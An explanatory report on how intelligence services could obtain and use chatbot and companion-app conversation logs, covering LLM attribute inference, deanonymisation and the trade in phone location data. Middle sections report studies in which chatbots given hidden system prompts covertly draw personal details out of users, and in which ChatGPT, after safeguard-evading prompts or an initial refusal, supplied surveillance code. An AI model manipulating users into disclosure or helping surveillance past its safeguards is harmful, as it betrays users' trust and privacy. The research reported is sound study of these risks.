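# Chat assistants and companion apps as sources of intelligence for governments

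## What do chat assistants and companion apps know about their users?

A chat assistant is a general-purpose AI program that converses with users, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek. A companion app, such as Replika, Character.AI or Talkie, offers an AI character that its makers present as a friend, partner or confidant. Both run mostly on company servers rather than on the user's phone, and the companies keep much of the data. A user's conversation log consists of the stored text, voice and files from their exchanges, along with the times and account details. People tell these programs about illnesses, debts, affairs and trouble at work, so the logs could be useful to domestic or foreign intelligence services.

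A government can obtain such data in four ways. It can buy the data, usually from a data broker, a company that gathers personal data from many sources and sells it. It can legally compel the company holding the data to hand it over. It can control that company, either as its owner or through owners it can direct. It can also steal the data, for instance by breaking into the company's servers or bribing an employee.

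OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, probably has the largest store of conversations. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) of 29 September gave a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users across its products. Web traffic gives a rough idea of how other chatbots compare. At the start of January 2026, ChatGPT had 64.5% of worldwide traffic to chatbot websites, Gemini 21.5% and DeepSeek 3.7%, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb that the law professor Theodore Christakis cites in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). Those shares leave out phone apps.

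About half of American adults use chatbots, and one in ten turn to them for emotional support or advice, according to June 2026 Pew Research Center findings cited in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026). Only one in 25 use them for companionship, so people probably do much of their confiding in general assistants. Still, people had downloaded companion apps 220 million times by July 2025 (many will have tried one and dropped it), and Character.AI alone had more than 20 million monthly users that year. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) counted 489 companion apps in Apple's and Google's app stores.

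### The path of a message

Suppose a woman tells a companion app that she has hardly slept since her transfer and is thinking of leaving her husband.

At that moment the words are in readable form on her phone. The app can read them, and so can a keyboard from another maker if she has installed one. Other companies whose code is in the app may also be able to read them. App makers usually include software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code from other companies that handles tasks such as adverts, sign-in or crash reports and can send data to those companies. An SDK generally runs with the same permissions as the app. It might collect her sentence, or only the fact that she opened the chat screen at 23:40, depending on how its maker wrote it and what the app's maker passes to it.

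The app then sends the message over the internet with encryption in transit, the ordinary kind that protects web pages and online banking. Her phone and the receiving server agree on a secret key. Anyone on the line between them (the café's wifi, the phone company, an agency tapping a cable) gets scrambled bytes, along with the server's address, the time and the rough amount of traffic. The server has the key because it must read the message to answer it, so this encryption doesn't hide the text from the company. Many companies also route traffic through a content delivery network, an outside firm that handles web traffic and commonly decrypts it before passing it on.

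Software on the app company's servers looks up her account and assembles a package for the model. A language model by itself retains nothing from one request to the next, so the package has to include earlier parts of the conversation as well as her new sentence. It also has to include the instructions that define the character and anything relevant from memory, which is the set of facts about a user that an assistant keeps between conversations. Whoever receives the package gets all of this along with the new sentence.

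The package goes to the inference provider, the company whose servers run the model. For ChatGPT, that is OpenAI, which also makes the app. The maker of a small companion app is more likely to rent a model from a larger firm, sometimes through a reseller that forwards the requests. Each of these companies can ordinarily read the text it handles, because a model cannot process text that is still encrypted in the usual way.

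Curiosity, a small software vendor, describes such an arrangement. Its assistant forwards chats to OpenAI, and Curiosity says that OpenAI stores them for 30 days and that it cannot see them itself. If so, OpenAI learns more from the chats than the company the user chose, though she may never have thought about OpenAI. Apple's devices can also pass requests to ChatGPT. If the user has linked her account, these exchanges go into her ChatGPT history, according to OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations*.

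A user who looks up the rules can easily read the wrong document. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) does not cover content that the company processes for business customers, including those who build their own apps on its models. For the woman in the example, what the inference provider may keep would depend on its contract with the app's maker, and she has no obvious way to see that contract.

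The answer travels back along the same chain, and the app company saves both sides of the exchange in the conversation log. The inference provider may also keep a copy unless it has promised zero data retention, which means not storing prompts and answers after processing a request. Companies commonly encrypt stored logs too, but if they hold the keys, their systems and authorised staff can still read them.

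Some company staff read users' conversations. In February 2026, Christakis compared the published policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini's interface warns users about this. All five also pass data to outside vendors, for safety checks among other things, and users can seldom find out which vendors get readable text and which get a redacted version. Because Christakis worked from public documents, his findings show what the companies permit themselves to do, but not how often people read chats.

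### What accumulates

The best-documented inventory of user data is in OpenAI's US privacy policy, updated on 18 May 2026. Account data includes the user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. Content includes prompts, files, images, audio, video and data from connected services. The company also records the IP address, the device and its identifiers, the time zone and the dates and times of access. It works out a general location from the IP address and collects a precise one from the phone's GPS if the user allows it.

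Two entries cover data from outside the conversation. If a user connects her phone's contacts, OpenAI uploads her address book, checks who in it uses its services and tells her when others join, so people who have never opened ChatGPT can appear in its records. Advertisers may also give OpenAI information about purchases that users of its cheaper tiers have made from them.

A companion app may hold less than this, or store it less carefully. But most of these items are hard to avoid collecting, and several of them can each link a log to a person. A user who never types her real name can still be identified by her card payment, the email address she signed in with, or the fact that she connects every night from the same flat.

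Unlike a transcript, a voice recording captures stress, hesitation and a voice that others may recognise. It can also pick up people in the room who never agreed to be recorded. Christakis notes that OpenAI keeps audio and video clips for as long as the chat stays in the user's history.

Memory, by contrast, condenses a long record. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a new memory system for ChatGPT that revises stored facts over time to keep them relevant, according to *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026). Users then don't have to explain their situation again. Anyone else who obtained the memory would have a short, fairly current profile of the user without having to read most of the record.

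Deleting chats shortens these periods, with exceptions. OpenAI promises to remove deleted conversations within 30 days, but it keeps material longer when the law requires it, for security reasons, or when it has banned the account. Google can keep Gemini chats for up to three years if a reviewer has seen them, and the user cannot delete the reviewed copies. Another of the five companies that Christakis studied keeps chats for five years instead of 30 days if the user lets it train on them, although she can still delete them.

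### Agents and connected accounts

Until recently, a conversation log held roughly what its user had decided to say. Agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks on the user's behalf, can also get information from the user's accounts. OpenAI's agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and on 2 December 2026 the company opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each dot has its own computer and works across the connected apps (OpenAI, 2026, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*). Examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include a dot that catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and one that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier. These tasks require some access to the bill or the purchase.

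Other features extend the reach further:

- With Gmail, Calendar or Drive connected, ChatGPT can fetch what a request needs, and OpenAI allows eligible information from those apps to help personalise it if memory is on.
- Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans can set tasks that start whenever a new email arrives, and ChatGPT's browser can stay signed in to websites between tasks. OpenAI adds, in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), that it does not store the usernames or passwords. A session that stays open can give access to an account without them.
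- A finance feature lets users connect bank accounts, and ChatGPT stores key details as "financial memories". Ridhi Shetty, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, that such data can expose a person's habits, vulnerabilities and relationships even without full account numbers.
- Computer History, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026, logs what a user clicks and types on a Mac. The log itself stays on the machine temporarily, but the memories that ChatGPT makes from it remain until the user deletes them, as Tech Brew reported.

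It is hard to tell from outside how much of a connected mailbox OpenAI stores, and an agent's ability to read a mailbox doesn't mean the company has copied it. Still, the people who wrote those emails had no say in whether the mailbox was connected.

AI products can also collect data without a chat interface. According to *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the US digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the grammar checker Grammarly has gradually become an AI product that stores much of what people type while using it, and AI features in the PDF reader Adobe Acrobat can lead users to accidentally send private documents to cloud servers.

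### Compared with a search history or a private message

Search engines have stored queries for decades, but Christakis thinks people disclose more to chatbots. He accepts that both kinds of company process what users type on remote servers, keep it to improve the service and may use it for advertising. Somebody with a worrying headache gives a search engine two or three keywords. The same person may tell a chatbot how long it has lasted, whom they have kept it from and why they cannot afford a specialist. The woman in the earlier example might have searched for "insomnia new job" without mentioning her husband, and a search engine would not usually have asked about him.

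Private correspondence is a closer comparison. EFF argues that chat logs are as personal as email and that police should need a warrant to read them. The comparison seems right about sensitivity, but the technology differs. When two friends write to each other, the company that carries the message does not need to read it, so some messaging services can use end-to-end encryption, where only the friends' own devices hold the keys. A chat assistant's model has to process the message to reply, so the readable text must reach a machine that the company or its supplier runs.

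In a British study that Christakis cites, 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 45% of Americans thought chatbot companies should never store health information.

### From stored data to intelligence

Intelligence services use personal data to identify people, such as the person behind an anonymous account or the staff of a particular laboratory, and to locate them. They also look for debts, grievances, vanity or loneliness that might make an approach succeed, then try to recruit people or put pressure on them, sometimes through their relatives. They also want the secrets that people handle at work. A conversation log could in principle serve any of these purposes. The network addresses and times of use help to identify and locate people, while the text is more useful for the other purposes.

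A log can exist without any government having it. A state has access to the data when one of the four routes is open, for example when a statute lets a ministry demand it or a broker offers it for sale. The state has collected the data once an agency has a copy in its own systems, and has used it only when an officer or a program has drawn on it to decide something, such as whom to follow or approach. Access, collection and use each need their own evidence. The text of a law can establish access, but establishing collection takes something like a contract, a court order or the traces of a break-in. Use is the hardest to document, because intelligence services seldom reveal which source led them to a person and may collect far more than anyone reads.

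## What could an intelligence service learn from conversations, and can a chatbot draw out more?

Someone who reads a conversation log can often work out a good deal that the user never stated. Researchers use the term "attribute inference" for guessing facts about a writer, such as home town, job, income or health, from remarks that do not mention them. Detectives have long done this by hand, but language models do it much faster because they have learned from enormous amounts of text which expressions, complaints and habits go with which places and occupations.

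### What a model can infer

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) describe a Reddit user who complained about always getting stuck at the same intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, placed the writer in Melbourne because this unusual turn is characteristic of driving there. The researchers pasted a person's comments into a prompt, listed the attributes they wanted and asked for three guesses at each, ranked by likelihood.

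The researchers tested GPT-4 on 520 real Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They first read the profiles themselves, sometimes using a search engine, and recorded what they could infer about each person's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4's first guess matched theirs 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses matched most often on sex (97.8%), followed by 86.2% on location, 71.6% on occupation and 62.5% on income. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took about 1/240 of the time.

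Those scores cover only the 1,066 facts that the human readers had found with reasonable certainty, or about two of the eight per profile, so nobody tested whether GPT-4 could guess the income of somebody whose comments held no clue to it. After commercial anonymisation software had deleted place names and similar details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time.

People write differently to a chatbot than they do on Reddit, so *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) studied chats about mental health, using simulated ones to avoid exposing real patients. One model played a person whose details came from a US national health survey and was told to treat personal information as private, while another played the chatbot. A model that saw only the transcript then tried to guess 21 of the person's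 attributes.

Across 240 conversations with about twelve user messages each, it found evidence for an average of nine attributes per conversation, about a third of the profile. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. The user's level of distress had no measurable effect, and conversation length had little.

Mental health conditions showed up in nearly every conversation. The model found evidence of occupation in 108 conversations and guessed it correctly in about two thirds of those, but it could guess the person's region in only one. The simulation accounts for part of this difference. When Wang and colleagues compared their chats with real counselling transcripts, the simulated users revealed about as many attributes overall, but they brought up symptoms too often and seldom mentioned their age, sex or education. Real logs would probably contain more biographical details and fewer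 diagnoses than the simulated chats.

Character seems much harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared several models' guesses with people's scores on a short personality questionnaire. Even the best model's guesses about whether a person is reserved had a correlation of only 0.05 with the scores, close to chance. Such guesses would give a recruiter little help in predicting how somebody would react to an approach.

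### An evening's remarks

Suppose the woman with the companion app, who has hardly slept since her transfer, types the following over one evening, without ever giving her surname, her employer or her town.

| What she writes | What she states | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| "Ferry was off again so I was late, then a queue to hand phones in." | She was late for work. | She commutes by ferry to a site that bans phones. The time of the message and the ferry company's notices may identify the route. |
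| "Tom can't move up till the girls finish their Highers." | Tom lives elsewhere for now. | Highers are Scottish school exams, so she has daughters of about 16 to 18 and is probably over 35. |
| "I keep getting nights because nobody else has the ticket." | She works nights. | She holds a qualification that few of her colleagues have. |
| "Still paying off the move, and the allowance isn't till March." | She owes money. | Her employer moved her, and she will be short of cash until spring. |
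| "Doctor offered me something for sleep but I'd have to tell work." | She has seen a doctor. | Her job has medical rules, and she is keeping a health problem from her employer. |
| "You're the only one I've told about Tom and me." | Her marriage is in trouble. | She may have nobody else to confide in. |

The ferry, the exams and the scarce qualification help to find her. The other remarks suggest ways to approach her, such as offering money or threatening to tell her employer about the pills. Some of the guesses could easily be wrong. Prisons ban phones too, so a model might mistake a technician at a naval base for a prison nurse. Whoever holds the full log can resolve such doubts using her payment details and network address. Someone with only the text would have to work out who she is, and someone who had tapped only the encrypted traffic would have far less information, though sometimes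 enough to guess the topic.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well AI agents with web search can identify who wrote such text. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the result to an agent. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so they were probably easier to find than most.

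Another of their tests used material closer to a chat log. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews that an AI conducted with 125 scientists about their work. Of the 33 who had talked about their past research, the agent named nine correctly, as far as the researchers could tell by checking by hand, and two wrongly. Each search in these experiments cost between $1 and $4. Scientists publish under their own names, which makes them much easier to identify than, for example, a night-shift technician with less of a public record.

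### Can a chatbot draw out more?

In all these cases the person had finished writing before anyone analysed the text. Intelligence officers also use elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation without them noticing the purpose. A chatbot can do the same if whoever controls it gives it the right instructions. Staab and colleagues simulated this with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to find out where users lived, their age and their sex. The simulated users had instructions not to reveal these details, but the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time.

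Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran the experiment on people. They built twelve chatbots by combining three freely available models with four system prompts, the standing instructions that an app's maker gives a model and the user doesn't see. One prompt was ordinary. The direct prompt told the model to ask for personal information at every turn, and the user-benefit prompt told it to help first and then ask. The reciprocal prompt told it to also offer sympathy, share short stories about other people's experiences and assure the user of confidentiality. The models refused when simply asked to collect personal details, but complied when the prompts cast them as investigators building a profile.

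The team randomly assigned each of 502 people to one of the twelve. Participants chatted about whatever they liked, filled in a questionnaire, and only then learned the study's full purpose. Software counted the personal details they had given in 103 categories.

- The ordinary chatbots collected almost nothing.
- The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them. But people noticed. One wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated."
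- The reciprocal chatbots collected less than those two and clearly more than the ordinary ones. Participants trusted them about as much as the ordinary ones, and none reported feeling uncomfortable.

The pushier chatbots also drew more false information. The researchers checked what participants typed against the recruitment site's records and confirmed 40 cases of false information. Of these, 33 involved a direct or user-benefit chatbot and four a reciprocal one. A service that wanted accurate data would therefore choose the reciprocal version and accept less of it. When the researchers instead used a form to ask for personal details in return for a more personalised chat, 24% of people disclosed any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to the malicious chatbots.

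Memory can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users with details from US census data, and each held 80 conversations with an assistant that either could or could not consult its notes on earlier ones. In the first conversation, the two assistants learned the same amount. Later, the one with memory would mention something from its notes, such as a change of shifts, and the user would confirm it and add a detail, which then went into the notes. After the opening message of a conversation, users revealed an actual fact in 18.5% of their messages to the assistant with memory and 12.1% of their messages to the one without.

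Refusing to answer did little to protect the simulated users. They refused more often when the truth was sensitive, such as having no health insurance, so after a refusal the model's next guess moved towards the sensitive answer. In a pilot with eight real people, the model inferred more about each of them with memory on. Kaneko and colleagues removed most of the effect by telling the assistant not to state or assume such facts about the user, and its answers stayed nearly as good.

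Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, mostly Replika. The users shared more as weeks went by and the character remembered what they had told it, and one said it was easy to "overshare, especially by mistake". They were more guarded with ChatGPT, which one described as a very intelligent box. To protect themselves, several gave fake names, and others held back photos or used a separate email address.

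These precautions offer little protection if someone analyses the text. One participant was happy to type anything because they thought text, unlike a photo of their face, could not really be traced back to them. The Hacker News results suggest otherwise, at least for people who leave other traces online. Several participants worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it knowing too much.

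None of this research tested people with security clearances or counterintelligence training. Zhan and colleagues recruited paid volunteers for a single session of about twenty minutes, and their software counted personal details such as age, hobbies and income, not secrets from work. Most of what people disclosed was harmless, most often their age, hobbies and country. Training might make cleared staff harder to draw out, but the experiments can't show by how much, or what happens over a year of nightly conversation, which is how people use companion apps.

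### Finding a hundred people among ten million

Suppose an app has 10 million users and 100 of them interest a service, say because they work on submarine propulsion. A model reads everyone's chats and flags those who seem to fit. It has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it flags 99 of every 100 people who fit, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it passes over 99 of every 100 people who don't.

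The filter finds 99 of the 100, but it also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 people, or 99,999. The service now has a list of about 100,000 names, and roughly one in a thousand belongs on it. Assuming 99% accuracy is also optimistic. When the model in Wang and colleagues' experiment guessed someone's occupation, its first guess was right 65% of the time.

An agency could use an AI model to read all these conversations cheaply. Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. If 10 million users each generate 2,000 tokens of chat a day, the total is 20 billion tokens. Reading one day's chats would cost $4,000 at an assumed price of 20 cents per million tokens, or $100,000 with a stronger model at $5 per million. An agency could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, so that no outside company would see what it was looking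 for.

A second pass improves the result far more than it raises the cost. Say a stronger model reads a month of chats from each flagged person, which is 6 billion tokens and costs $30,000. If it is as accurate as the first filter and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, it keeps 98 of the 99 real targets and only about 1,000 other people, so about one in eleven of those still flagged is a real target. Having an agent look up each of the remaining 1,100 people, at the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues paid, adds a few thousand dollars. They also used two stages to match accounts at scale, with a cheap model picking a likely candidate and a more expensive one checking it.

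Adding models removes false alarms only when the models make different mistakes, and some innocent people's chats closely resemble a target's. If the first model wrongly flags a retired submariner, a novelist or a student writing a thesis on reactors, a second model reading the same text is just as likely to do so. If a tenth of the false alarms are like this, about 10,000 remain however many models read the chats, and fewer than one flagged person in a hundred is a real target. To rule these people out, a service needs another kind of information, such as where their phones are during the working day.

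The arithmetic reverses if a service already has a laboratory's staff list and can look up accounts by email address or phone number. It then has no need to sort ten million people, and each log it opens belongs to someone it cares about. Lermen and colleagues make a related point about their own tests, in most of which every account had a real match to find. They warn that when matches are rare, most guesses will be wrong.

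### Officials who use the assistants

A chat assistant will help write some of the software a service needs for this kind of work. Between March and May 2026, Hussain and Vincent put 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website, including one for the specifications of a hidden listening network in an apartment block (*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, 2026). ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests in plain language and 40 of the 55 that used tricks to get round its safeguards. Some answers began with a refusal but then supplied working code. Hussain and Vincent chose the requests to show the range of possible answers, so the counts don't measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Such help probably matters more to a small police force or a private snoop than to a large intelligence service, which has its own engineers.

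People who appear to work for states have asked ChatGPT for help with surveillance. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code for a tool that monitors social media. According to The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025), the tool's promoters claimed that it could collect real-time reports on anti-China protests in Western countries. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) that it had banned another group of accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had sought help with planning surveillance and profiling critics.

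OpenAI learned all this from its users' conversations. It gave the fullest example in its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, where it said it had banned an account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. This person had regularly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against China's critics at home and abroad.

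The user also asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. According to the cybersecurity news outlet CyberScoop, the user returned weeks later with prompts indicating that the operation had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI then found accounts posting similar hashtags and memes. Its report also described operators who posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident, and others who forged county court documents to get social media posts taken down, as Taiwan News reported.

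The link to Chinese law enforcement is OpenAI's finding. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected the allegations as groundless, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). The matching posts support at least the claim that the prompts concerned a real campaign. If OpenAI is right, someone whose job was covert work typed the details into a foreign company's product just to improve the prose. This is the closest thing to evidence about trained personnel, but it concerns a few careless users doing an office chore, and no chatbot tried to draw information out of them.

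The pattern came up again in October 2026, when OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian influence operation in Latin America. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators hid their location with VPNs. They used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI says it shared information about the case with the relevant authorities, so a government has probably received some of what the operators typed, or at least a summary of it, without buying it, stealing it or ordering OpenAI to hand it over.

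### Would it be worth a service's trouble?

Warnings about cleared staff began well before these cases. *Chatbot Honeypot* (2023), an opinion article in Scientific American, argued that companion apps could work like thousands of digital honeypots, traps in which an agent uses romance or sex to obtain secrets. Security rules discourage people with clearances from talking about their work, or the toll it takes, with anyone close to them, so a sympathetic chatbot that is always available may appeal to them all the more. The writer created a companion called Jed, which asked on the first morning, "So what do you do?" The writer saw no sign that the most popular apps were exploiting anyone and worried more about imitations from unknown developers. At the time, there was no counterintelligence guidance for users of such apps.

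In May 2026 John V. Berry, a lawyer who represents people with security clearances, wrote in ClearanceJobs that questions about AI use were already coming up in clearance cases in the US intelligence community. In his example, someone uses a chatbot to organise tasks and draft summaries, types in a little more detail each month in the belief that it is harmless, and later has to explain this to an agency. Berry adds that using a companion app doesn't by itself disqualify anyone. His account shows that US agencies take the risk seriously, but he gives no example of a foreign service using what a cleared person had typed.

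One objection is that intelligence services have better sources than chatbot conversations. They intercept calls, break into phones and recruit informants, and they already collect more than they can read, so ten million chat logs would add to the backlog. Hussain and Vincent describe an American programme called SKYNET, which analysed the communication records of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate the probability that each had links to terrorism. It faced the same problem of finding rare targets in a large population.

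The objection is strongest for a domestic service looking for unknown people, since it can usually get phone and bank records, and chat logs would mostly add false alarms. It is weaker for a foreign service that already has a target. That service cannot send a warrant to the target's phone company, and it could not learn from phone records that she resents her transfer or hides her sleeping pills. It can also keep logs for later. A student who tells a chatbot about his debts is of no interest today, but in ten years he may have a job that makes him worth looking up, and the service could then search its copy.

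## How did location data from ordinary phone apps end up for sale?

An intelligence service that has narrowed ten million chat users down to a thousand would want to know where those people's phones spend the working day, and it could probably buy that information. For years, data brokers have sold phone location records taken from prayer apps, games, dating apps and even a spirit level app. The makers of these apps wanted income from free products and found that they could make money from their users' location data.

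Brokers get the data mainly by paying app makers to include the brokers' code in their apps, or by monitoring the automatic auctions that fill advertising slots.

### Paid code inside the app

X-Mode, a broker in Virginia, relied mainly on its own software development kit (SDK) for location data. On its website, X-Mode promised the maker of an app with 50,000 daily users in the United States $1,500 a month, or three cents per user, according to *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps*, an investigation for the technology site Motherboard (Cox, 2020).

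The app maker adds the SDK and publishes the app. A user who installs it sees a request for her location, and she agrees because a prayer app needs it to find the direction of Mecca. X-Mode advised app makers to ask when users are doing something that clearly needs location, because people are more likely to agree then. This advice came out in a case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, later brought against the company, *In the Matter of X-Mode Social, Inc*.

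When a user lets an app see her location, the permission also covers any software development kit (SDK) in the app, which is code supplied by another company, because phones have no separate location setting for it. Precise location is usually accurate to about 160 feet and sometimes to 10, according to EFF's *Developers Beware* (2026). The SDK reads the latitude, longitude and time and sends them to its owner with the advertising identifier, a code that Apple's or Google's software gives each phone so that advertisers can recognise it across apps. The broker X-Mode combined its SDK data with records from other brokers, took in more than 10 billion location points a day and sold them to hundreds of clients.

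### Listening in on the auction

In the other method, the broker needs no agreement with the app maker. Many free apps fill their advertising slots through an ad auction, also called real-time bidding, which takes a fraction of a second:

1. A user opens a screen with an empty advertising slot.
2. An advertising SDK in the app collects data about her and her phone and passes it to an exchange as a "bid request". This includes the advertising identifier and, if she has location turned on, her coordinates.
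3. The exchange sends the request to companies that might want the slot, sometimes thousands of them.
4. Each company decides what to offer, and the winner's advert appears.

By then, the losing bidders have received the same data as the winner. The exchanges' terms may forbid them to keep it, but a bidder can ignore those terms. The FTC accused Mobilewalla, a data broker in the US state of Georgia, of doing this. Mobilewalla estimated that about 60% of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from auctions, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*. It collected about 77 million advertising identifiers with locations in 2018 and more than 273 million in 2019. For many other phones, it recorded the name of the app that sent the request but no location. A bid request from a companion app would show every bidder that the phone's owner uses such an app.

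App makers often don't know what data the advertising code in their apps sends. In the summer of 2026, EFF reviewed the instructions for dozens of advertising SDKs and found four, from InMobi, BidMachine, Verve and Huawei, that use location by default once the app has permission. BidMachine stated in its instructions that it did not collect precise location. EFF then examined the network traffic of two apps containing BidMachine's code, a QR code scanner with more than 50 million downloads and a speedometer with more than 10 million, and saw precise coordinates going to the company. BidMachine corrected its instructions but kept the default. EFF confirmed from Verve's published code that it rounds coordinates to two decimal places, but this still narrows a phone's location to about half a square mile. Location data can raise the price of an advert, which gives SDK makers a reason to collect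 it by default.

### From an identifier to a name

The table shows an invented record for the woman with the companion app. The FTC and heise online's *Apparent data leak at position data collector Gravy Analytics* describe the fields it uses.

| Field | Value | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising identifier | 7c1e…09af | Links this record to all the others from her phone |
| Latitude and longitude | 55.9617, −4.8180 | Places the phone to within about 11 metres, if the reading is accurate |
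| Time | 12 November 2026, 18:52 | Shows when she was there |
| App | A tide-times app | Can be sensitive in itself, for example with a pregnancy tracker |
| Phone | Maker and model | Helps to tell phones apart |
| Network | Phone company and IP address | Can link the record to other online activity |

Anyone with the data can sometimes work out whose phone it came from, although brokers have described such data as anonymous because the records contain no names. They can sort the records by identifier and plot them on a map. Most people's phones are at home at night and at or near a workplace during the working day. If 40 people live in a block of flats and 3,000 work at a naval base, only one person may do both. That person's name can then be found in a property register or telephone directory, or on a doorbell.

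The woman in the example works nights and has to hand in her phone, which would mislead a program that treats every night-time cluster of locations as a home. A person looking at the map would do better, because her trail would stop at the gate of the base in the evening and start again there in the morning, and the phone would spend most of the day at her flat.

Brokers can also identify people without analysing their locations. Some offer to match advertising identifiers with names and postal addresses, and Mobilewalla bought phone numbers already linked to identifiers. In a March 2020 company email, Mobilewalla also said it could find home addresses accurately because it could store longer histories cheaply.

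### X-Mode and Muslim Pro

Muslim Pro, a prayer and Quran app, had more than 98 million downloads when Cox tested it in 2020. He recorded a phone's network traffic and saw the app repeatedly send X-Mode the phone's precise location, the time, the phone's model and the name of its wifi network. Will Strafach, an iPhone researcher, also saw the iPhone version send location data to X-Mode. Muslim Pro's privacy policy named two other location companies but not X-Mode.

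Apps with X-Mode's code sent their data to a particular web address, so Cox could check whether an app was sending data there. Australia's competition regulator had published the address in an October 2020 report, and Strafach's team, which made the privacy app Guardian, had published it too. Cox found the same traffic in a step counter, a storm tracker, a dating app called Muslim Mingle and another called Iran Social, one of a family of apps for particular countries.

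Cox looked at archived copies of X-Mode's website that listed two defence contractors as customers. Sierra Nevada Corporation builds combat aircraft for the US Air Force, and Systems & Technology Research provides data analysis to intelligence analysts. X-Mode said it did not work with either company but did not deny having done so in the past. Senator Ron Wyden then told Cox that X-Mode's lawyers had confirmed, in a call with his office that September, that the company was selling data from phones in the United States to military customers through contractors. The lawyers refused to name the contractors or the agencies. X-Mode told Cox that its work with such contractors was international and mainly concerned counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and predicting Covid-19 hotspots.

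There is good evidence for each link in this chain, but nobody has published a Muslim Pro user's record from a military database, and Cox knew of no operation that had used such data. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole*, a policy paper from a US law institute, goes slightly beyond this evidence by stating that the Department of Defense bought the app's data. US Special Operations Command did confirm to Cox that it had bought a separate location-data product, Babel Street's Locate X, for missions overseas.

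Several app makers said they had not known where the data went. Antoine Vianey, who made the spirit-level app, said he cared whom he contracted with but had missed the two defence companies on X-Mode's list. After the article appeared, Muslim Pro said it would stop sharing data with X-Mode, and the makers of Muslim Mingle and Iran Social had already added notices asking for consent. X-Mode transferred its business to a successor, Outlogic, in 2021, but by then the trade had many other suppliers. The Markup's *Gay/Bi Dating App, Muslim Prayer Apps Sold Data on People's Location* (2022), based partly on data from a former X-Mode employee, reported that the family safety app Life360 had sold precise locations to about a dozen companies, including X-Mode.

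### Gravy Analytics and Venntel

Gravy Analytics, another Virginia broker, got its data from other suppliers. The FTC said in December 2024 that Gravy claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from around a billion phones. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, a customer could draw a boundary around a place and get the identifiers of the phones that had been there, or follow one phone continuously. Gravy's subsidiary Venntel sold data to US agencies, including the border and tax authorities.

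On 4 January 2025, an intruder told the data broker Gravy Analytics that they had got into its cloud storage. They had apparently used a stolen access key, according to the company's *Notification of a Personal Data Breach to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority* (2025). The hackers claimed to have taken 17 terabytes, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Data Broker Experiences Massive Cybersecurity Breach*. They published only part of the data, and experts told Reuters that this part appeared to be genuine.

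The leaked files listed 15,396 apps, including Tinder, Grindr, Candy Crush, pregnancy trackers, Muslim prayer apps, Christian Bible apps and even VPN apps, which people install to protect their privacy. 404 Media's *Candy Crush, Tinder, MyFitnessPal* concluded that much of the data had come from ad auctions. Zach Edwards, an analyst at the security firm Silent Push who reviewed some of the files, called this the first apparent public proof that one of the largest brokers selling to governments was using auction data.

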